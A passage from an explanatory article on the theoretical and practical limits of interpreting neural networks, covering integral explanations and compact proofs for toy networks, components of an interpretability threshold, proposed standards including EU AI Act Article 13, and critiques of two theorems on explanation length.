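To check this, let θ = k(a + b)/2 + φ. The last factor in the integral becomes cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)), which equals cos(2θ)cos(k(a + b − c)) plus a term with sin(2θ). The sine term cancels between positive and negative θ, and the integral of max(0, cos θ)cos(2θ) around the circle is ⅔. The result is the same when the first cosine is negative.

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. For 50 + 20 and c = 11, the difference a + b − c is 59, which is a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1. One frequency alone would leave little margin between the correct answer and some wrong ones. At frequency 12, the cosine for the wrong answers 6 and 16 is 0.994, but at frequency 18 it is −0.99, so the groups together separate them clearly from 11.

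This replaces a list of activation patterns, one for each input, with a rule that gives the patterns from the units' phases. In each group, the active units are approximately those whose phases lie in one half of the circle, and that half rotates as a + b changes. Yip and colleagues expect that a full description of the layer, which has about 131,000 weights, would need a width and a phase for each unit (1,024 numbers), plus the groups and some details of how the network embeds the circles.

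### How good is the integral explanation?

The proof of the error bound starts by splitting ReLU into two parts, max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first part is linear and contributes nothing to the integral, so a computer can handle it separately with a table. For the second part, the curve's height changes by at most 2 per unit of φ, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from φᵢ. Adding up these differences bounds the total error, with a further term for small departures from exact phase doubling. The calculation uses only the widths and phases, so one result covers every a, b and c.

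| Frequency | Actual error | Proven limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The errors are fractions of the integral's average size. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so all four limits are informative, but they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof assumes that the errors of all the rectangles add up, while many of them cancel. Yip and colleagues do not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

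Running the layer on all 3,481 inputs takes about 228 million multiplications, because each input requires about 65,500. An ideal check would read each weight and each input once, taking about 69,000 steps. The bound on the integral needs even fewer steps, since their number grows with the number of units plus the number of possible answers. These figures ignore constant factors, but the gap widens as the numbers to be added get larger.

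The bound does not prove that the network adds correctly, because it leaves out the linear half of ReLU, the connection that bypasses the layer, and the weaker frequencies in each unit. When Yip and colleagues applied the same method to the whole of ReLU, the bound for frequency 12 was worse than guessing zero, and the bounds for the other three frequencies were only 5 to 19 per cent better than guessing zero. They leave a bound on the network's complete scores to future work.

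According to the integral explanation, the scores should shrink when cos(k(a − b)/2) is close to zero, which would make the network unreliable for some pairs of numbers. The formula from this explanation accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the scores, but a simpler one without the shrinking accounted for 98 per cent. The explanation omits a weaker second frequency, twice the first, that is present in most units and raises the correct answer's score exactly where the main frequency is weak.

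Yip and colleagues also trained 150 more networks with different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. These 100 networks had 358 frequency groups, and in 295 of them the actual errors were all below 0.1. The median proven limit on the error for those groups was 47 per cent of the error from guessing zero. The explanation therefore applies to many networks trained on this task, but not all. Finding it took a lot of mathematical work by hand, and Yip and colleagues say that practical use would require automated tools.

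### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring an explanation by how quickly it lets one check a network. They studied small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These transformers have one attention layer and no ReLU units, so they are not piecewise linear, but the method does not depend on the kind of network.

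A proof here consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights always gives a lower bound on accuracy, and a record of that calculation for a particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. At one extreme, running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs gives its exact accuracy. At the other, a proof of length zero shows only that the accuracy is at least zero.

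The networks attend about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, then copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation and ran them on 151 trained networks. The table gives averages.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
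| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking how two parts vary together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Shortest approximations of two parts | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because, in these networks, correct answers on certain simpler sequences guarantee correct answers on all the sequences that combine them. The next proof is another 16 times shorter but loses 25 points. It takes fewer operations than there are inputs, so it cannot process each input separately.

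A proof must use the worst-case value for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the correct answer's lead in case A and 0 in case B, while another part adds −9 in case A and 0 in case B. The lead is never below 0. A proof that bounds the parts separately combines their worst values, 0 and −9, and can guarantee only that the lead is at least −9. Tracking which values occur together raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent for roughly the same number of operations.

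Better explanations also gave tighter bounds without making the proofs longer. Some of the proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, and networks that came closer to this pattern tended to have higher proven accuracy. But the bounds became useless when Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores. Each simplification introduced a small error, and the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual combined error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across a network.

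In late 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross applied the compact proof method to ReLU networks that had learned to compose permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers, which researchers had found convincing, gave no useful guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source, because they measure both accuracy and simplicity.

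All of these proofs concern toy tasks whose inputs a computer can list in full. For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. If 512 units each have an error of size e with a random sign, the total is usually around 23e, while the worst case is 512e. Such an estimate would be much tighter, but it would no longer rule out an input on which all the errors have the same sign.

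## What the limits imply for an interpretability threshold

No kind of description in the earlier sections is short, exact and easy to query for every network. Anyone who requires a network to be interpretable therefore has to say which of these qualities its description may lack, and by how much.

### The parts of a threshold

An interpretability threshold sets five things:

- the maximum length of the description, ℓ
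- the permitted error, ε
- the set of inputs that the description must cover, S
- the queries that a user must be able to answer from it, Q
- the time that the user may spend on each query, t, and the tools available

A network f meets the threshold if some description of length at most ℓ defines a function g with

|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S

and lets the user answer every query in Q within time t. A looser version could allow larger errors on a small share of S.

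Leaving out one part can make the demand trivial to meet. Without a time limit, any network's weights would meet it, provided ℓ is at least their length. Without a stated set of inputs, a developer could meet it by describing the network's behaviour on ten convenient examples.

When ε is above zero, the user's answers are about g, not f. If the user proves that g never exceeds 5 on S, they can conclude only that f never exceeds 5 + ε on S. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside S.

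It also matters whether the threshold applies to one network or to all networks of some kind. The hardness results concern whole families of networks, so an engineer may be able to meet the threshold for a single network even if a general rule would fail.

### Three proposed standards

In Zachary Lipton's 2016 account, a model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton did not define "reasonable", but argued that the limits of human capacity narrow it to a range of several orders of magnitude. He also pointed out that a large linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network. A model can be long but need little work per prediction. For example, a balanced decision tree with a million leaves needs only about 20 tests per input.

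In *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), Daniel Filan asked for tools that turn a network into something like pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The outline may use high-level steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", as long as each step has its own outline, and so on down to pieces of the network small enough for someone to understand with pen and paper within an hour. Putting the pieces back together must give the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter.

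Filan's standard limits the size of each piece but not the number of pieces. If an hour were enough for 100 parameters, a model with 7 billion parameters would take 70 million hours. A team could share that work, though, and would have to study a repeated piece only once. People understand laptops in much the same way, since nobody keeps the whole design in mind. In a later essay, *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, Filan adds that the transparency method and the way its results are interpreted should both rely on trusted algorithms, which generally excludes machine learning systems. He wants the system judged before deployment, so that it has less chance to behave badly before anyone notices.

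Article 13 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information, including the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The word "complete" applies to these instructions, so the Article doesn't require a complete description of the function the system computes.

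| Part of the threshold | Simulatability | Mechanistic transparency | Article 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Whatever a person can work through | No limit on the whole | "Concise", with no figure |
| Error | None | Differences that don't matter | No figure |
| Inputs | All | All | The intended use |
| Query | What is the output for this input? | How does the network compute its outputs? | What does this output mean for the deployer? |
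| Time | "Reasonable", by hand | An hour for each smallest piece | No figure |

None of the three requires answering questions such as whether any input leads to a dangerous output. A person who can simulate a network on any given input may still have no practical way to find the worst input.

### What experiments with people show about size

In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues published experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Only some participants could see the model's coefficients. The models were functionally identical and differed only in presentation.

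People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's coefficients were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, for example on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the coefficients overloaded them with information. A description can therefore make one query easier to answer ("what will the model predict?") and another harder ("is this prediction wrong?"), which is a good reason to name the queries in a threshold.

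In 2019, Isaac Lage, Emily Chen and colleagues tested how people use decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Participants had to predict the output for an input, check a proposed output, or say whether a change to the input would change the output. The rules concerned fictional recipes and medical treatments for aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Newly defined concepts slowed people down most, longer rule lists had a smaller effect, and repeated terms made little difference. This pattern held across the tasks and both topics.

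The result about new concepts matters for Filan's standard because pseudocode shortens a description by introducing named steps, each of which the reader has to learn.

Neither study finds a maximum length for an interpretable description. The largest linear model had eight features and the rule lists had at most about ten lines, while even a linear classifier for MNIST images has 784 coefficients per digit. The participants were online workers with a few minutes of practice, and an engineer who spends months on one network might understand much longer descriptions.

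### An inequality between performance and length

Even without a measured limit, a theorist can ask whether exact explanations must become too long for anyone to understand. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex task, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They assume that an interpretable explanation must at least be short, without defining interpretability further, and prove a theorem about length.

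The theorem measures performance by log-perplexity. An AI system that gives the correct output a probability of 1/8 has a log-perplexity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has a log-perplexity of zero. The complexity of a task is the average of C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints the correct output y when given the input x. C(y|x) is a conditional version of the Kolmogorov complexity from the third section. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision.

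The proof turns an explanation into a way of printing y:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the probability that the system gives each possible output.
2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to the probabilities.
3. Write down a number that identifies the segment for y. A segment of length 1/8 takes about 3 bits to identify, and in general the number of bits is about the log-perplexity.

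The explanation and this number are together enough to print y, so they cannot be much shorter than C(y|x). Averaging over inputs and correct outputs gives

average log-perplexity + average of (ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)) ≥ average C(y|x) + c

where ℓ is the length in bits of the explanation for input x. The constant c is the same for every AI system, but depends on the interpreter. If the average complexity is 1,000 bits and the log-perplexity is 100 bits, the explanation needs about 900 bits, apart from the constant and the logarithm.

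The inequality holds for any program that assigns probabilities to outputs. Its proof does not refer to neural networks, so the result is not specific to activation regions or ReLU units.

### Testing the conditions

Some tasks that people find very hard are simple under this measure. In chess, a short program can find the best move by searching every continuation, although it would take far too long to run. C(y|x) is therefore small, so the inequality allows a short, exact explanation of a perfect player. Suzuki and Wang list running time among the things their theory leaves out.

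C(y|x) also cannot exceed the length of the output by more than a constant, because a program can contain the output. For a digit classifier, the output takes fewer than four bits, so the inequality gives no useful limit on the explanation of a single MNIST image. A list of the ten digits' probabilities counts as a completely faithful explanation for that image, even though it gives no reasons.

For a whole system the limit can be much higher, because a long list of inputs can be treated as one input. Suppose a system has memorised a million random ten-digit telephone numbers and always gives the right number for a name. Its log-perplexity is zero and the numbers contain about 33 million bits, so an exact explanation of the whole system must take about 4 megabytes, minus whatever the interpreter already contains.

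Good performance has to mean a low log-perplexity, which is a stricter requirement than performing as well as possible. For example, almost every sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The best possible predictor gives all sequences the same probability, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits, and "all sequences are equally likely" explains it completely. A system can therefore perform as well as possible on a complex task and still have a short, exact explanation.

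Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that replacing complexity with average unpredictability would make their inequality useless for bounding length. They show that the two can differ by any amount, using a system that must always produce one fixed string that no short program can generate. Reciting a memorised book is a more familiar case. But when a language model writes something new, many continuations are acceptable, and the fixed-string example doesn't show how much of the text's complexity is just unpredictability. Suzuki and Wang also concede that nobody can realistically compute the complexity of such a task. They think it is high because no program wrote well before large language models.

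The definition of faithfulness also allows an explanation to be shortened by moving information into the interpreter. If the interpreter already contains a book, the title is enough to explain a system that recites it. The constant c has to account for all the information in the interpreter, and an interpreter that could turn ordinary English into exact probabilities would be a very large program. Using a second neural network as the interpreter would shorten the explanation, but that network would also need to be explained. Filan's requirement of trusted algorithms is meant to prevent this.

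The theorem covers only exact explanations, but it also limits approximate ones, because an approximate explanation of one system is an exact explanation of some other system, a stand-in. In the 1,000-bit example, a 100-bit explanation can describe only a stand-in with a log-perplexity of roughly 900 bits or more. Users who accept this poorer performance can have an exact explanation of the stand-in.

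### Must an interpretable explanation be short?

Suzuki and Wang support their premise with figures on human capacity. A person reading 238 words a minute without a break would read about 4 billion bits of English text in a year. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters, at eight bits per parameter, has 56 billion bits, which would take about 14 years to read.

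They also answer the objection that a long explanation can be easy to understand if it is regular, like the string "01" repeated a million times. Because that string is regular, it has a short equivalent, the instruction to repeat "01" a million times. They therefore argue that if no short explanation exists, no long but regular one exists either.

This reply assumes that a long explanation must be regular to be interpretable. A telephone directory is a counterexample. Its numbers follow no pattern, so it has no short equivalent. Yet anyone who knows the alphabet can find a number within a minute, without reading the whole directory, and see exactly where the answer came from. For this query, only the part the user reads and the instructions for finding it have to be short.

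The premise holds for other queries, such as whether two people share a number. To answer that, someone would have to compare a million entries or trust a computer to do so. If the threshold requires one person to know the entire description, the capacity figures also apply directly. So the theorem supports a claim about understanding a whole system at once, but not a claim about every reasonable kind of interpretability.

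Neural networks are also less convenient than directories because a single output can depend on nearly all the weights. This gives reason to doubt that a particular network has a usable long description, but the inequality doesn't rule one out.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the important parts of a system's behaviour. This is sensible advice for large language models. Their broader conclusion, that AI governance should always assume that explanations are unfaithful, goes too far, because an exact explanation may be possible for a small network, a restricted set of inputs or a query that needs only part of the description.

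### Explanations simpler than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f, with some error allowed. It measures the complexity of the two functions by their Kolmogorov complexities, K(f) and K(g), and models human understanding as a limit k on K(g).

The central theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then f and g differ on at least one input. This is almost true by definition, because if the two functions agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). For the same reason, the shortest exact explanation has length K(f).

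Rao takes this to mean that no representation simpler than the model can explain it perfectly. That is true only if "the model" means its shortest possible program. The stored weights can be much longer, for example when the network contains units that cancel each other. The theorem also doesn't establish how many inputs g gets wrong, and there may be only one such input.

A further theorem shows that if k is below K(f) by more than a constant, the worst error is at least the smallest possible distance between a correct output and a different one. For a classifier that counts each wrong class as an error of 1, the explanation must therefore misclassify at least one input. For a network whose outputs can be any real number, the bound is zero, because a different output can be arbitrarily close to the correct one. The bound also doesn't increase as the explanation gets shorter.

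It is easy to construct a complex model with a short and accurate explanation. Suppose a model's inputs are 20-bit strings, and its output for each string is either 0 or 0.001, chosen at random in advance. Describing this function exactly takes about a million bits, but "the output is always 0" describes it with an error of at most 0.001.

Rao also considers functions that give a random yes or no for each string of n bits. According to the theorem, for almost every such function, any explanation more than slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This claim is too strong. For n = 20, the full table has 1,048,576 bits, but a description that copies three quarters of it and answers "no" everywhere else takes about 786,000 bits and is wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs.

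The proof multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that a given one is accurate enough. The result is small only when the explanations are shorter than about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, or 189,000 bits for n = 20. The theorem holds within that range, and it shows that for most functions even a rough explanation must be long. But trained networks are not random functions, and an explanation would use their regularities.

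Rao shows that describing a function of d inputs whose slope never exceeds L, with error δ, takes at most on the order of (L/δ)^d log(L/δ) bits. The description divides the input space into small boxes and lists one value for each. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that any function needs that many bits.

The proof of the theorem meant to show this wrongly assumes that a program of k bits can divide the input space into at most about 2ᵏ regions. "Apply T a million times", where T is the tent function from the second section, is a very short description of a function with 2^1,000,000 pieces. A constant function also contradicts the theorem, since a few words describe it exactly. Even if the theorem were correct, it would require only about d log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs, not exponentially. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov showed in 1959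 that some functions of limited slope do need exponentially many bits, so the worst case is as bad as Rao suggests, but many functions need far fewer.

Restricting the inputs can greatly lower the upper limit. If the data have 1,000 coordinates but lie close to a surface with 10 dimensions, the exponent in the limit falls from 1,000 to 10. With boxes a tenth as wide as the range of the data, the limit falls from 10^1,000 boxes to about 10 billion. But the shorter description is valid only near that surface.

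### From the theorems to regulation

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error. Rao argues that a capable model's complexity may be far above the human limit, and that the error must stop being negligible as this difference grows. The error bound doesn't support the claim about growing error, because the bound doesn't increase with the difference. Lengthening the input strings of the model with outputs of 0 and 0.001 can make it as complex as one likes, while "always 0" remains just as accurate.

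The random functions do support a weaker conclusion, that any rule with fixed limits on length and error will exclude some possible models. They don't establish whether it would exclude the models that people want to use.

According to Rao, Article 13 may be contradictory for complex models, because it requires interpretable outputs while high-risk systems must remain accurate. But the Article doesn't require a short description that matches the system on every input. A deployer may be able to interpret a credit score correctly using an error rate and a list of the main factors. The theorems would apply if a regulator or court read "sufficiently transparent" as a demand for exactness, but the wording doesn't require that reading.

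The practical proposals in *The Limits of AI Explainability* don't depend on the faulty steps. Rao recommends that regulators state a maximum complexity and a maximum error, and set them separately for each purpose and set of inputs. That covers three parts of a threshold but leaves out the queries and the time. Rao also wants regulators to check that a requirement is feasible before imposing it. A developer can show that it is feasible by producing a suitable explanation, but showing that none exists is much harder because high Kolmogorov complexity generally can't be proved, as the third section explained.

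### The threshold applied to a small network

With each parameter rounded to eight bits, the third section's network of 784 inputs, 32 hidden units and 10 outputs takes 203,600 bits, or about 25 kilobytes. If this rounded network is the one we need to explain, its parameters describe it exactly.

This description passes both capacity tests that Suzuki and Wang use. It takes about 27 minutes to read at their rate, and it is shorter than the record for memorised digits. These comparisons are generous, because English is much easier to read than random digits. Written in decimal, the parameters would contain about 61,000 digits, which would take eight and a half hours to read aloud at two digits a second. However, a person can look at the 32 sets of incoming weights as 32 small pictures on one page, which takes a minute and may give a rough idea of what each unit responds to.

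Whether the network passes the rest of the threshold depends on the query. The table assumes that a person needs ten seconds per multiplication and that a computer solves 1,000 linear programs a second.

| Query | With a computer | By hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are the ten scores for this image? | Well under a second | About 71 hours |
| What is the affine function on this image's region? | Under a second | Up to about 700 hours |
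| What is the highest score for "4" that any image can get? | Up to 50 days, checking every activation pattern | Not feasible |
| Does the network ever mistake a readable 4 for a 9? | No answer until someone defines "readable" | No answer until someone defines "readable" |

Blank pixels need no multiplication, and only about a fifth of the pixels in a typical MNIST image have ink, so the 71 hours fall to about 14. That is still a long time for one prediction, so the network isn't simulatable in any ordinary sense, even though its description is short.

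The 50-day figure is for checking all 4.3 billion patterns. A good verification program skips most of them and would probably be much faster. With 64 hidden units, the network's description would only double, to about 51 kilobytes, but the exhaustive search would take about 585 million years. A limit on description length therefore doesn't guarantee that a user can answer queries in time.

The question about readable 4s is the one people would most naturally ask. A list of regions cannot settle it, even with unlimited computing time, because readability is not a set of linear inequalities on pixels. Someone first has to define which images count as readable, and any definition precise enough for a computer may leave out images that people can read.

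### Which limits block which demands

| Limit | Demand that it blocks | Ways around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponentially many regions | A list or tree of all regions for every network | Describe the regions by a rule, or list only those that contain data |
| Too few short programs | An exact description much shorter than the weights, for most weight settings | Permit some error, or cover fewer inputs |
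| Hardness of queries | Quick answers to every query about every network | Restrict the networks or the queries, or accept "unknown" as an answer |
| Hardness of checking | A short proof of every correct description | Use networks designed to be easy to check, or accept evidence from samples |
| Inequality of Suzuki and Wang | A short, exact description of a system that reliably gives outputs with no short program | Let users look up only the part they need, or use a stand-in that performs less well |
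| Random functions, as in the corrected theorem of Rao | A short and fairly accurate description of every possible function | Apply the threshold only to functions with enough structure |
| Human capacity | Working through a large network by hand | Use a computer, or divide the network into parts that people can study separately |

A method that avoids one limit may still face another. Allowing a small error can shorten a description, but checking that description is still coNP-complete. A list of only the regions that contain data can't rule out a dangerous output in the other regions.

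A threshold that allows "unknown" as an answer must also set a minimum rate of definite answers. Otherwise, a program could meet it by answering "unknown" to every query, since such a program never makes a mistake and always finishes on time.
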